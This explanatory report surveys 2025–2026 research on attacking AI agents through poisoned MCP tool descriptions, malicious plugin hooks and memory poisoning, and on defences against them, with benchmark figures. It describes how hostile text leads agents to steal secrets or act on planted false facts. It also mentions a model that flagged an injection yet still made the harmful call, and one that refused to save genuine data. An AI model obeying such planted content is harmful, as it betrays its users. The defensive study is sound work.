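In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models with 11 agent frameworks (libraries for building agents) and one direct connection to the model. They gave each agent a harmless task, a legitimate server and a hostile one, and planted a secret file for the attack to steal. Across 45 scenarios, attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid runs. The table shows some of the models.

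| Model | Successful attacks | Valid runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 201 | 527 | 38.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted the attacks much better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 was twice as vulnerable as Mistral Large 2. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is how much each developer invests in safety training. In 4 of the 10 successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model's output identified the tool description as a prompt injection, but the model still made the harmful call.

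These rates depend heavily on the test. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox but only 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's study, which used different attack texts and a different definition of success. Shaikh and Montaruli also did not measure how well the models completed their tasks without an attack, so a model that was bad at calling tools would have looked secure.

They also define success broadly. They confirmed that the secret had reached their server in only 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks (2.8% of all valid runs). That figure probably understates the danger, because in about half of the successful attacks the agent called a tool on the hostile server that only recorded the call. A real attacker's tool could have forwarded whatever it received.

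None of the frameworks inspected tool descriptions, and attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time in nine of the 12 setups. The framework Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, largely because it refuses to load two tools with the same name. This blocked 14 scenarios in which the hostile server had copied a trusted tool's name.

### Getting an agent to choose the wrong tool

An agent with thousands of tools can't fit all their descriptions into its prompt. It may use a retriever, a program that scores each description by its similarity to the user's request and passes only the top few to the model. The model then picks one. An attacker who wants the agent to use a hostile tool has to get it past the retriever and then get the model to pick it.

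In *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested this on eight models and four retrievers. They added one hostile tool at a time to a library of 199 legitimate tools and to another of 9,650. For each library, they chose seven tasks and worded each one 100 ways to check whether the attack depended on the user's exact words. The attacker could not see the library, the retriever or the model.

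GPT-4o chose the hostile tool 96.43% of the time with the small library and 85.14% with the large one. Even with the large library, the retriever included the hostile tool in its top five results 95.14% of the time. Without an attack, the same model chose a suitable tool at least 98% of the time. Cruder attacks, which consisted mainly of instructions to pick the tool, succeeded at most about 32% of the time against GPT-4o, partly because the retriever rarely selected their descriptions.

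Defences did little to help. The attack succeeded 99.71% of the time against a model trained with StruQ, a method that teaches models to separate instructions from data. A detector that looks for unusual wording, set to flag less than 1% of legitimate descriptions, missed 85.71% of the hostile ones produced by one version of the attack. In the version of their paper for NDSS, a security conference, Shi and colleagues also found another detector, DataSentinel, insufficient. They tested only models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current models.

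Unlike a description that redirects other tools, this attack requires the agent to call the hostile tool. Calling it can be damaging in itself. If the invoice company's agent always chose an attacker's scanner, the attacker would receive a copy of every invoice.

### Updates that run commands

Some plugins can do harm without influencing the model. A harness, the software that runs the agent loop, often supports hooks, which are settings that run a command on a particular event, such as a session starting or a file changing. The harness runs the command itself, so even a model that resists every injection cannot block it.

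Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust*, studied plugins that are harmless when installed but gain a malicious hook in a later update. In a demonstration with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the harness loaded three new hooks from an update without notifying the user or asking for approval. It treated the user's consent to install the plugin as permission for the new commands.

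The researchers ran 40 attack cases on each of 25 combinations of harness and model, for a total of 1,000 runs. They counted a run as a success only if the attack achieved its full intended effect, such as stealing a planted password, and 77.0% of runs did. The success rate varied by harness, from 52.5% for Claude Code to 92.5% for Hermes. The choice of model made no difference to the overall rate in Codex, but it did in some other harnesses because the model's actions affected whether the event that triggered the hook occurred.

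Li and colleagues also compared hooks with poisoned descriptions, using 50 attack goals from MCPTox. Hooks that carried out the attack directly succeeded in 46 cases. Hooks that only inserted the hostile description into the prompt, leaving the model to decide what to do, succeeded in 28. The model's judgement explains only part of this gap, because the second kind of hook never started in 12 of the 50 cases.

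All these rates apply only when the victim has installed the plugin and received the update, and the study did not measure how often that happens. The test machines also contained only artificial files and passwords, and a company's security policies might block some of the attacks.

Microsoft Defender detected none of 40 malicious plugins, although a hook contains an ordinary computer command, which conventional security software might be expected to find. A general code scanner found 19, and a set of rules written specifically for hooks found 20. Together the three tools missed 47.5% of the malicious plugins, but they raised no false alarms on 40 harmless ones.

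### Counting vulnerabilities in MCP software

Microsoft reports 99 CVEs (entries in the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities) for MCP-related software in 2025. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* (Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues), a report from the security company Trend Micro, counts 95 for MCP servers in the same year and none in 2024. A stricter count in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) kept only 24 of 119 records from January 2025 to February 2026. In 72 of the removed records, "MCP" did not clearly refer to the protocol, since the abbreviation is also used in other fields, such as chip design.

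Figures for 2026 are less settled. Girnus and colleagues forecast 180 to 280 for the year, while Forkast's *The Structural Cost of the MCP Security Crisis* reports just over 40 by early August. The lower figure probably reflects a narrower count rather than safer software. EngineerIT's *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold* reports that Kaspersky, a security company, recorded 935 vulnerabilities across all AI and language-model services in the second quarter of 2026, ten times as many as in the last quarter of 2025.

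These counts mostly cover coding mistakes, not hostile tools. In 18 of the 24 cases that He and colleagues confirmed, the software failed to check its inputs properly. A poisoned description doesn't need a mistake in the tool's code, so it would not normally appear in the catalogue. Coding mistakes still matter because attackers can sometimes exploit them through an agent. Anthropic's server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code, used to pass unchecked inputs to the command line, so an attacker who influenced those inputs through prompt injection could have run commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic fixed the flaw in December 2025.

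### What the standard controls miss

The makers of agent software generally leave it to others to vet tools. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of tool-related weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected them all. The developers of LangChain, a widely used framework, replied that their library is supposed to pass on information from MCP servers unchanged. Microsoft, responding about its AutoGen framework, said its documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. The company that installs a tool therefore has to do most of the checking, for which Microsoft recommends inventories, version pinning, signatures and scanning.

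An inventory lists the plugins, servers and tool descriptions that each agent uses. If the scanner's supplier turns out to be dishonest, the invoice company can quickly find which agents are affected. But the inventory doesn't show whether a tool is safe, and it omits any tool the company doesn't know about. Forkast reports that developers set up many MCP servers outside official channels.

Version pinning means the company keeps using the version it has reviewed until someone approves a new one. For a tool on the supplier's server, a version number is not enough, since the supplier could change the description without changing the number. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest storing a hash of each description (a short code calculated from the text) and comparing it at every connection. A different hash means the text has changed. This catches a hostile update to the description, but not a description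 that was hostile from the start or a change in what the tool does while its description stays the same. Pinning can also delay security fixes such as Anthropic's.

A digital signature proves that the holder of a particular key published a file and that nobody has altered it since. It would stop a stranger from replacing the invoice scanner with a fake, but it would not show that the scanner is safe, because a dishonest supplier can also sign a hostile description. In the hook attack, the same publisher issues both the harmless version and the malicious update, so both could carry valid signatures. Li and colleagues recommend requiring separate approval for new hooks, which would stop that attack if the person approving the hook recognised the malicious command.

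Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner to find instructions hidden in tool descriptions. It searches for suspicious phrases, encoded text and unusual length, and it caught 20 of their 45 attack scenarios. Some of the other 25 placed the hostile text outside the description, and others worded it like an ordinary policy. The scanner also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%), six of them because they legitimately told the agent to use a related tool. That false-alarm rate would be a nuisance for incoming email, but it is more tolerable here because the company scans a tool only when it installs or updates it. A scanner that reads descriptions one at a time can also miss an attack spread across several of them, such as ShareLock, which *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) cites.

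The invoice company can also limit the damage from a hostile tool that passes all these checks. A tool's description can directly influence only agents whose prompts include it, so the company could give the scanner to a separate agent that cannot make payments. That agent might still return a false account number, but the payment software could reject any account not in the supplier database.

Neither measure would stop a malicious hook, because the harness runs it outside the model. The company would have to restrict what the hook's command can reach. In tests by Li and colleagues, attacks that needed a remote connection to control the computer succeeded 41.7% of the time on average across the harnesses, and attacks meant to make lasting changes succeeded 55.3% of the time. They attribute these relatively low rates to restrictions on network and file access. In Codex, both kinds of attack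 failed every time.

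## How does false content get into an agent's memory?

If the payment software accepts only accounts in the supplier database, the invoice company is safe only while that database is correct. The records agent can change the database, and it relies partly on notes it saved in earlier sessions. An attacker who gets a false note into the agent's memory no longer needs hostile text in the prompt on the day of the payment. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the main difference from ordinary prompt injection is that the attacker needs only one successful write.

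### What an agent remembers

Attackers target an agent's long-term memory rather than its short-term memory, the context window, because long-term entries return in later sessions. Long-term memory can hold three kinds of content. Factual memory contains statements about the user or the world, such as a supplier's bank account. Experience memory records past tasks and their outcomes, such as how the agent resolved an invoice that didn't match its purchase order. Procedural memory contains instructions that the agent can load and follow, such as the steps for adding a new supplier. Dash and colleagues consider procedural memory the most serious target, because a false procedure directly determines what the agent does instead of only informing its reasoning, as a false fact does.

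Some memory systems save a whole interaction, while others keep a summary or a list of extracted facts, which affects how much of an attacker's text survives. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted text in a tool result and inspected the memory of five systems. Four of them stored some form of the text in at least 97% of runs. The fifth, Mem0, did so in only 61%, possibly because the language model it uses to extract facts drops some of the planted text.

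### Four ways to write a memory

Dash and colleagues distinguish four channels through which agents write to long-term memory, according to what starts the write and what decides its content.

In the simplest case, text in the prompt explicitly tells the agent to save something, and the agent saves it as given. An employee might ask the agent to remember that the office closes early on Fridays. But a forged email could also ask it to keep a new account number on file, and the agent may treat that request as if an employee had made it.

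Many agents also have a standing policy in the system prompt to save whatever seems relevant, so nobody has to ask them to save a particular fact. The agent reads that the stationery supplier has moved to another bank, judges that this will be useful next month and writes a note.

Agents may also write to memory when they summarise. When the context window fills up or a session ends, the model condenses the history, and the result can go into long-term memory. After a morning of invoices, the summary might state the supplier's new account as fact and leave out that the only evidence was an email from a stranger.

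Finally, some agents turn a finished task into a reusable skill. Suppose a forged invoice tells customers to confirm their details on a website before paying, and the agent does so. If the rest of the task succeeds, the agent may save the whole sequence, including the website visit, as its procedure for that supplier.

Of the four channels, only an explicit instruction specifies what the agent stores. In the other three, the model selects what to keep, so the attacker's text doesn't have to contain an instruction.

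### Nine weaknesses in three layers

These channels are open to attack because of nine weaknesses, which Dash and colleagues group by where they occur.

| Layer | Weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Model | It can mistake outside content for a command; it loses track of which source a statement came from |
| Prompt | Rules about what to save are vague; instructions for summarising don't separate trusted from untrusted sources |
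| System | Nothing checks an entry before the software stores it; all sources share one context window; outsiders can influence when summarising happens; nothing inspects new skills; self-improvement can entrench a poisoned skill |

The last weakness applies only to agents that revise their own skills. These agents treat every step that ran without an error as validated, so a hostile step survives each revision, and later steps may come to depend on it.

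Some of the nine overlap. For example, failing to inspect skills is a case of failing to check stored entries, limited to one channel. The grouping still helps a company decide what to fix. The company can rewrite a vague saving rule itself, but it probably can't retrain the model, and most of the system weaknesses require changes to the agent's software.

### Commands and plausible facts

Early attacks on agent memory assumed more access than someone who can only send an email would have. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known examples. In AgentPoison (2024), the attacker could write directly to the agent's memory store, and poisoning less than 0.1% of it gave a success rate of at least 80%. MINJA (2025) required no access to the store, but the attacker had to send the agent queries that led it to create the malicious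 record itself. Dash and colleagues study a weaker attacker, who controls only some of the outside content that the agent reads.

They describe six classes of attack. Three leave a pattern that a filter could detect:

- *Explicit command insertion* tells the agent to save something.
- *Conditional command insertion* makes the write depend on a routine reply from the user.
- *Salience-driven compaction poisoning* repeats a claim so that a summary treats it as important.

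The other three use content that looks legitimate:

- *Policy-conformant fact injection* presents a false statement as ordinary information worth keeping.
- *False precedent insertion* supplies a fake record of a successful past task.
- *Skill-procedure insertion* adds a hostile step to a task that the agent will turn into a skill.

To measure these attacks, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases covering tasks such as email, file handling and web browsing. They ran it on OpenClaw and on HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. In each case the agent first does a task that exposes it to hostile content, and a language model judges whether the agent's memory contains the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. If it does, a new session starts with a related request, and the judge checks whether the agent's response reflects the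 planted entry. The table shows how often the write succeeded and, where it did, how often the entry influenced the later session.

| Attack | OpenClaw: write | OpenClaw: later influence | HERMES: write | HERMES: later influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Conditional command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Repetition before a summary | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
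| Plausible false fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False precedent | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Hostile step in a skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

Multiplying the two rates for each attack gives the chance that it succeeds at both stages. This chance averages about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES, a much larger gap than the one between their write rates.

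Since both agents used the same model, the difference must come from the software around it. HERMES has a more permissive policy for saving memories, and its threshold for condensing memory is only 2,200 characters, which hostile content can easily reach. It also copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a poisoned entry is present whether or not the agent looks for it. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool. The features that help HERMES with long-running work also make it easier to poison.

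The rates may not carry over to other models. GPT-OSS-120B was also among the more vulnerable models in Reflection AI's injection test and in Shaikh and Montaruli's test of poisoned tool descriptions, so a stronger model might save less false content. The follow-up request in MPBench is always about the planted entry's subject, which a real user might never bring up.

Another limitation is how the hostile content arrives. For email, Slack and web browsing, MPBench puts the content in the prompt beside the user's request, so the agent doesn't have to fetch it. The content is in a block labelled as external data, with an instruction not to trust it. It is therefore certain to reach the model, which a real attacker can't guarantee, and this would raise the measured rates. The warning, which the model might not get in practice, would lower them. It is unclear which effect is larger.

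### Newer models save fewer commands

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) compared six models on the same simulated back-office job, which involved details such as suppliers' payout accounts. Each model encountered 150 planted items. Claude Haiku 5.5 saved 6% of them to memory, while Llama 4 Maverick saved all of them.

The wording of the planted items also mattered. Llama saved everything, but the other five models saved something from only 34 of 290 bluntly worded documents (12%), compared with 132 of 250 plainly worded ones (53%). In OpenClaw, by contrast, attacks with a detectable signal succeeded more often on average. One explanation is that developers have trained newer models to distrust obvious commands, which would leave plausible statements as the main problem.

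A model can also be too cautious. GPT-6 Luna saved none of the eight genuine payout accounts that arrived in outside documents, so it later lacked details it needed.

### Why injection filters fall short

Plausible false statements are hard for filters to catch. Dash and colleagues tested four published injection filters on their memory attacks. The best, PromptArmor, uses a large language model as the detector. It caught about two thirds of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless examples. It caught 84.44% of attacks with explicit signals but only 42.50% of those without. DataFilter caught 23% of the attacks and wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless examples.

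Adapting the filters to memory attacks did not solve the problem. PIGuard's overall detection rate rose from 38% to 48% after retraining, while PromptArmor's fell from 68% to 62%.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, found an even larger gap with GPT-5.4-mini as the detector. It flagged 85% of hostile messages written as directives but only 6% of those that described false facts or made polite requests.

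The most extreme result comes from *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026), which tested the filter in Aegis, a memory product from Karunanidhi's own company. The filter detected 83% of the indirect injections in a standard test set, but it accepted all 360 plain false statements that Karunanidhi planted. Those statements contained no instructions, and their only flaw was that they were untrue. The test covered only one product, but any filter that examines only the text has the same limitation.

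### Stricter rules for saving

A check run when an agent writes a message to memory can cover the message's wording, who sent it, whether it contradicts existing records and what the agent might do with it later. Torres and colleagues tested such checks on five memory systems, each with four models. Their 16 attack scenarios used emails and calendar invitations. Without a defence, hostile content got into memory about 98% of the time.

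They compared three saving policies. Under the loosest, a language model simply decides whether an entry is likely to be useful, which stops few attacks unless the model rejects a lot of genuine content too. Under the middle policy, the model gives each entry four scores between 0 and 1, and a conventional program combines them into a usefulness score U and a vulnerability score V:

U = 0.6u + 0.4r

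V = t(1 − o)

Here u is the entry's expected future use, r is how reliable the information seems, t is high for instructions and low for facts, and o is high for a known, trusted source. The program saves the entry if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6.

An instruction from an untrusted sender has t = 1 and o = 0.2, so V is 0.8 and the program rejects it. New contact details from the same sender have t = 0.1, so V is 0.08. If the model rates those details as essential, U is at least 0.6 and the program saves them. The formula is good at stopping commands but weak against false facts, which may help explain why the middle policy still admitted at least 70% of hostile entries with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

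Under the strictest policy, a model checks each entry against seven items, including its source, any contradictions and whether someone could verify the claim. The program immediately rejects an entry if the model flags that it could change the agent's behaviour in a harmful way. A second model then checks for signs that the entry has manipulated the first. On average, this policy admitted 15% of hostile entries with the three commercially hosted models, but 77% with the small Llama 3.1 8B, which had trouble with the format. Torres and colleagues also tested a second screen that checks memories when the agent retrieves them. With both defences, attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time with the hosted models and about 20% of the time with Llama.

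The defence made the agents only slightly less useful. Torres and colleagues gave the agents a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events, then tested what they remembered and whether they called the right tools. With one memory system, A-Mem, the stricter settings lowered a 0-to-1 score for how closely answers matched the correct ones by 0.01 to 0.04 on most models. The effect was larger for some other combinations, particularly those using Llama. The attackers in these tests knew nothing about the defence, and Torres and colleagues chose the weights in the formulas by intuition, so a determined attacker might do much better.

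In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured how four simple defences affect token use and accuracy when nobody is attacking. Using a model to screen each conversation turn before saving anything blocked 9 of 2,250 turns and increased token use by 1.5%. Running all four defences increased it by 4.5%. None caused a detectable loss of accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. The provenance check never blocked anything because the test used ordinary conversations with no information about where each turn came from. The results therefore give little idea of how that check would affect the invoice company, which gets many of its facts from outsiders.

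A company can also restrict what its agents may save. Dash and colleagues recommend precise limits instead of a general rule to keep anything relevant. The invoice company could ban bank details from the agent's notes and keep them only in the supplier database. If the ban exists only in the prompt, the model may not follow it. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that defences in the prompt gave inconsistent protection across models and against adaptive attacks. A program that rejects any note containing an account number would be more reliable.

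### Keeping track of where a memory came from

Recording the provenance of an outside claim, meaning where it came from, lets an agent save the claim without treating it as established. The invoice company could keep the note about the supplier's new bank account and record that it came from an unverified email. One of Lin and colleagues' requirements for secure memory is that an auditor should be able to trace every entry back through any summaries and merges to its original source.

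Tracing a memory to its source is difficult because agents constantly rewrite their memories. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how summarising can remove both the suspicious wording and the record of the untrusted source while the harmful content survives. It proposes keeping the source in metadata that the platform controls and checking it again when the agent makes a tool call. *MemLineage* (2026) adds a digital signature to each entry and a record of which earlier entries it came from. Neither method can establish that the original content was true.

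The system also has to use the source information sensibly. Aegis ranks memories by a weighted sum of several scores, including similarity to the question and trust in the source. Karunanidhi shows that an untrusted memory can outrank a trusted one, other things being equal, if its lead in similarity is greater than

m = 0.7 × wₜ / wₛ

where wₜ is the weight on trust, wₛ is the weight on similarity, and 0.7 is the difference between the two trust scores. With the product's original weights, m was 0.175. The planted statements led by 0.32, so the defence had no measurable effect. Changing the weights raised m to 0.544, which kept most of the planted statements out of the top position. But when the genuine answers also came from untrusted sources, the new weights excluded every one of them, and accuracy fell from 86% to 4%. For a company that learns its suppliers' details from emails, that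 would be a serious failure.

Motwani tested a less drastic approach, in which the agent can use an outside fact once the user has confirmed it. Showing the models a label for each memory's source did not reliably stop planted items from causing wrong actions. They still did so in 15% of cases with GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% with Llama 4 Maverick, but at most 1% with the other four models. When a program outside the model enforced the labels, no planted item succeeded unless the simulated user approved it.

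When there were no attacks, enforcement lowered the share of requests that the agents completed correctly without involving the user from between 89% and 100% to 86%. Each run included 15 genuine facts from outside, and the user normally had to confirm or supply each one once, after which the agent stored it as the user's own statement. Asking once was enough only because the program kept trusted and untrusted entries apart. When the labels were visible but not enforced, merging entries could attach the untrusted label to the user's own answer, and cautious models asked for the same detail again.

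At the invoice company, an employee would have to confirm each new bank account once, a reasonable amount of work for a change that could redirect every future payment. Motwani's simulated user always answered correctly when asked for a detail, but a real employee might look up the account number in the same forged email.

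## What does a poisoned memory do in later sessions?

A note with a false bank account for the stationery supplier does no harm while it sits in the records agent's memory. The attacker gets paid only if the agent retrieves the note weeks later and then acts on it.

### Three conditions for delayed harm

An attack through memory succeeds only if the agent writes the attacker's content to memory, retrieves it in a later session and then acts on it. The chance that all three happen is

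P = w × r × u

where w is the share of attempts that leave a false entry in memory, r is the share of those entries that the agent later retrieves, and u is the share of retrieved entries that it acts on. A high rate at one stage reveals little by itself. If an agent saves 99% of planted entries but retrieves only 5% of them, the attack can't succeed more than about 5% of the time.

*Bad Memory* (2026) compares memory poisoning with cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a trusted website to deliver hostile code to its visitors. Memory poisoning resembles the stored form of that attack, in which the site saves the code and serves it to everyone who opens the page. Ordinary indirect injection resembles the reflected form, in which the site returns the code only in answer to a particular request. *Bad Memory* adds that neither AgentDojo nor OWASP's top-ten list of agent risks offers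 a method for testing whether an attack survives into a new session.

Several tests from 2026 separate what an agent stores from how that affects its later behavior. The benchmark in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) has 486 cases, run on an agent similar to OpenClaw. After the first session, the testers discard the conversation, keep only the agent's memory and files, and send a harmless request. If the agent then misbehaves, the cause must be something it stored. *MemHarmBench* (2026) also separates what an agent retains from what it later uses in its decisions.

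### Six models, stage by stage

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues tested six models that were current in May 2026. They built 700 pairs, each combining a document, such as a news article, legal filing or code, with a false memory that an attacker might want saved. The memory concerned the assistant's conversation in 500 pairs (for example, an invented brand preference) and an agent's actions in the other 200 (for example, always uploading exported files to an outside address). They counted a write only if a language model judged that the saved entry kept the attacker's meaning.

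For the later stages, the researchers put false memories for 400 of these goals into the store themselves, so that every model faced the same number. Half of the new requests were related to the false memory. The table shows the results for memories about an agent's actions. "Acted on" is the share of cases in which the agent carried out or attempted the attacker's goal once the memory was in its prompt.

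| Model | Written | Retrieved, related request | Acted on, related request | Retrieved, unrelated request | Acted on, unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% | 13% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 13% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 14% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% | 13% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% | 18% | 12% |
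| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% | 15% | 11% |

Multiplying the three rates for related requests gives a rough figure for the whole attack:

Claude Sonnet 4.6: 6.5% × 94% × 60% ≈ 4%

GPT-5.5: 91.5% × 96% × 79% ≈ 69%

GPT-5.5's overall result is about 19 times Claude's. Most of the gap comes from how often each model saves false memories, since GPT-5.5's write rate is 14 times Claude's. The retrieval rates are nearly equal, and GPT-5.5's rate of acting on the memory is only 1.3 times as high. If Claude had saved false memories as often as GPT-5.5 did, its overall result would have been about 52%.

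These products combine rates from separate tests. Claude's third rate is also based partly on memories that other models wrote, which the researchers used where Claude had not saved its own. Even when a user asked directly, Claude saved only 56.5% of the memories about agent actions.

Pulipaka and colleagues also followed the same memories through all three stages for every model except DeepSeek. With related requests, attacks on agent actions succeeded from start to finish in 3.0% of cases for Claude, 65.0% for GPT-5.5 and 66.0% for Kimi, the highest. In 100 attacks, Claude saved only three false memories, and it retrieved and acted on all three. Three cases are too few to show how Claude treats a false memory once it has saved one.

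For memories about conversation, Claude's advantage disappeared. The full attack succeeded against Claude in 52.0% of cases with related requests, compared with a low of 41.0% for GPT-5.4 and a high of 73.9% for Gemini. Claude saved fewer of these memories than GPT-5.4 did (72% against 94%), but acted on 82.5% of those it retrieved, against 45.6% for GPT-5.4. Claude seems to resist memories that contain dangerous instructions much more than those that contain an invented preference or personal detail.

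### Related and unrelated requests

When the user's request was unrelated to the poisoned memory, the full attack succeeded in at most 1% of cases for conversation and 5% for agent actions. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, relevance matters because a relevant memory looks like a preference or work rule that belongs to the task, so the model can follow it while appearing to do what the user asked.

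The low rates for unrelated requests, such as booking a meeting room, should give the invoice company little reassurance. The attacker needs the agent to use the false account number when an employee asks it to pay the stationery supplier, and the number is relevant to that request.

Memories meant to leak private data were among the hardest to plant, but once they were stored, every model acted on them more often than on any other kind. Models did so in 44% to 67% of tests, with related and unrelated requests combined. Sending a file is a normal part of an agent's work, so the harmful step doesn't stand out.

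How often false memories are retrieved also depends on the retrieval method. The rates in the table come from a system in which a second language model selects the relevant entries. Many products instead use a similarity search, which returns a fixed number of entries however poor the match. When such a search returned five entries from a store of 40 to 60, it included the false memory about agent actions for at least 98% of unrelated requests. These memories are worded like instructions for office or computer work, as are most requests to an agent. False memories about conversation appeared for only 3% to 6% of unrelated requests when the search returned five entries, but for 34% to 44% when it returned 15.

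From these figures, Pulipaka and colleagues estimate that attacks on agent actions could succeed in up to 27.5% of cases even with unrelated requests. This is probably too high, because it assumes that a model acts on everything the similarity search returns as often as on entries the more selective system picked. When the researchers put every memory into the prompt, the rate for the same model, Gemini, was 7%.

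A memory system can also affect how much weight an agent gives a retrieved entry. In tests by Torres and colleagues, agents acted on planted memories about 60% of the time on average. The rate was lowest for ExpeL, at 28% to 63% depending on the model. ExpeL stores records of past tasks and presents them as examples, so the model has less reason to treat their contents as fact.

### The software around the model

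Claude's low write rate is partly due to the setup it runs in. Pulipaka and colleagues ran three of the models in setups imitating ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each with its own system prompt, memory tool and way of presenting documents. The table shows how often each model saved the false memory in 100 cases.

| Model | ChatGPT-style setup | Claude-style setup | Gemini-style setup |
|---|---|---|---|
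| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 80% |

GPT-5.5 went from saving almost everything to saving almost nothing, with no change to the model. Some of Claude's resistance, however, came from the model. In the ChatGPT-style setup, Claude saved 56% of the memories about agent actions, while the other two models saved at least 94%.

Some products leave saving to a separate memory manager, which reads the user's question and the assistant's answer but not the document, so it can save a false claim only if the claim appears in the answer. This design lowered GPT-5.5's write rate for agent actions from 91.5% to 46.5%. As the manager, Claude Haiku 4.5 saved 24.3% of the false memories across all six assistants, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite saved 63.8%.

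The researchers also tried 25 attacks on each of four live products. The attacks produced the false memory 24 times in ChatGPT, 24 times in Claude, 22 times in Kimi and 16 times in Gemini. All these attacks had already worked in the laboratory, so the counts show that the weakness exists in real products but don't measure how common it is.

### How a false memory lasts and spreads

Each of those tests ended after one later conversation or task. For MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues built 155 sequences of up to 60 tasks, with a new session for every task. In 93 sequences, the agent stays in one area of work (office administration, travel, banking or team messaging). Another 31 mix all four areas, and the last 31 repeat the mixed sequences after a long record of harmless conversations. The hostile text appears once, in a tool result in the first session, and after that it can affect the agent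 only through memory. In the banking tasks, for example, the attacker wants the agent to send a small sum to a particular account.

The researchers distinguish two ways the text can reach a later session. In persistence, the agent retrieves an entry saved when the memory was first poisoned. In propagation, the agent creates a new entry or rewrites an old one during a later session, and that entry also carries the attacker's content. Suppose the records agent uses the false account in April and saves a record of the payment. In May it finds both the original note and the payment record, and the second seems to confirm the first. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such entries can make a hostile instruction look like an established practice.

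They mainly measured behavioural reach, the share of sequences in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal in at least one session after the first. They compared ordinary attack text with text strengthened for each memory system, using the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Memory system | One area, ordinary text | One area, strengthened text | Mixed areas | Mixed areas after a long history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
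| A-MEM | 45.7% | 71.0% | 46.8% | 31.5% |
| Memora | 38.7% | 66.7% | 60.5% | 45.2% |
| Graphiti | 24.7% | 30.1% | 25.0% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 16.7% | 50.5% | 37.9% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 14.5% | 39.8% | 32.3% | 21.8% |

A sequence counts as a successful attack if the agent follows the attacker in even one session, so these figures are higher than the risk in any single task. Agents followed the attacker in 8% to 21% of later tasks with ordinary text and in 9% to 46% with strengthened text.

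Graphiti and A-MEM both stored the ordinary text almost every time,

 but Graphiti retrieved it in 33% of later tasks, while A-MEM retrieved it in 90%. Graphiti keeps a full record of each session but returns only short facts drawn from it. In one banking run, the record contained the whole instruction, but the returned facts left it out. Memora can bring hostile text into the prompt even when the fact it retrieves is harmless, because it may then follow a link to the session the fact came from.

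The strengthened text also spread more. With ordinary text, 18% to 40% of the retrievals that contained hostile content included content that had propagated, depending on the memory system. With strengthened text, the range was 37% to 63%. A company that deletes a false note may therefore leave copies behind in entries that the agent wrote itself.

Testing only the first session would miss much of the harm. With Graphiti and the strengthened text, the agent did what the attacker wanted in the first session in 4.3% of runs, and in at least one later session in 30.1%. For Mem0, the figures were 9.7% and 39.8%. Part of the difference is because the later sessions offer more chances to go wrong.

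### What a long history changes

In the last group of sequences, the agent's memory already held an average of 48 harmless conversations, or about 500 messages, when the attack arrived. Four of the five systems still stored the hostile text in more than 95% of runs. They retrieved it much less often, because each system returns only a limited number of entries and the planted one was now among many others. Memora's retrieval rate fell from 74% to 44% of later tasks, and A-MEM's from 70% to 38%. When these two systems did retrieve the text, the agent acted on it about as often as before, in roughly 12% of cases.

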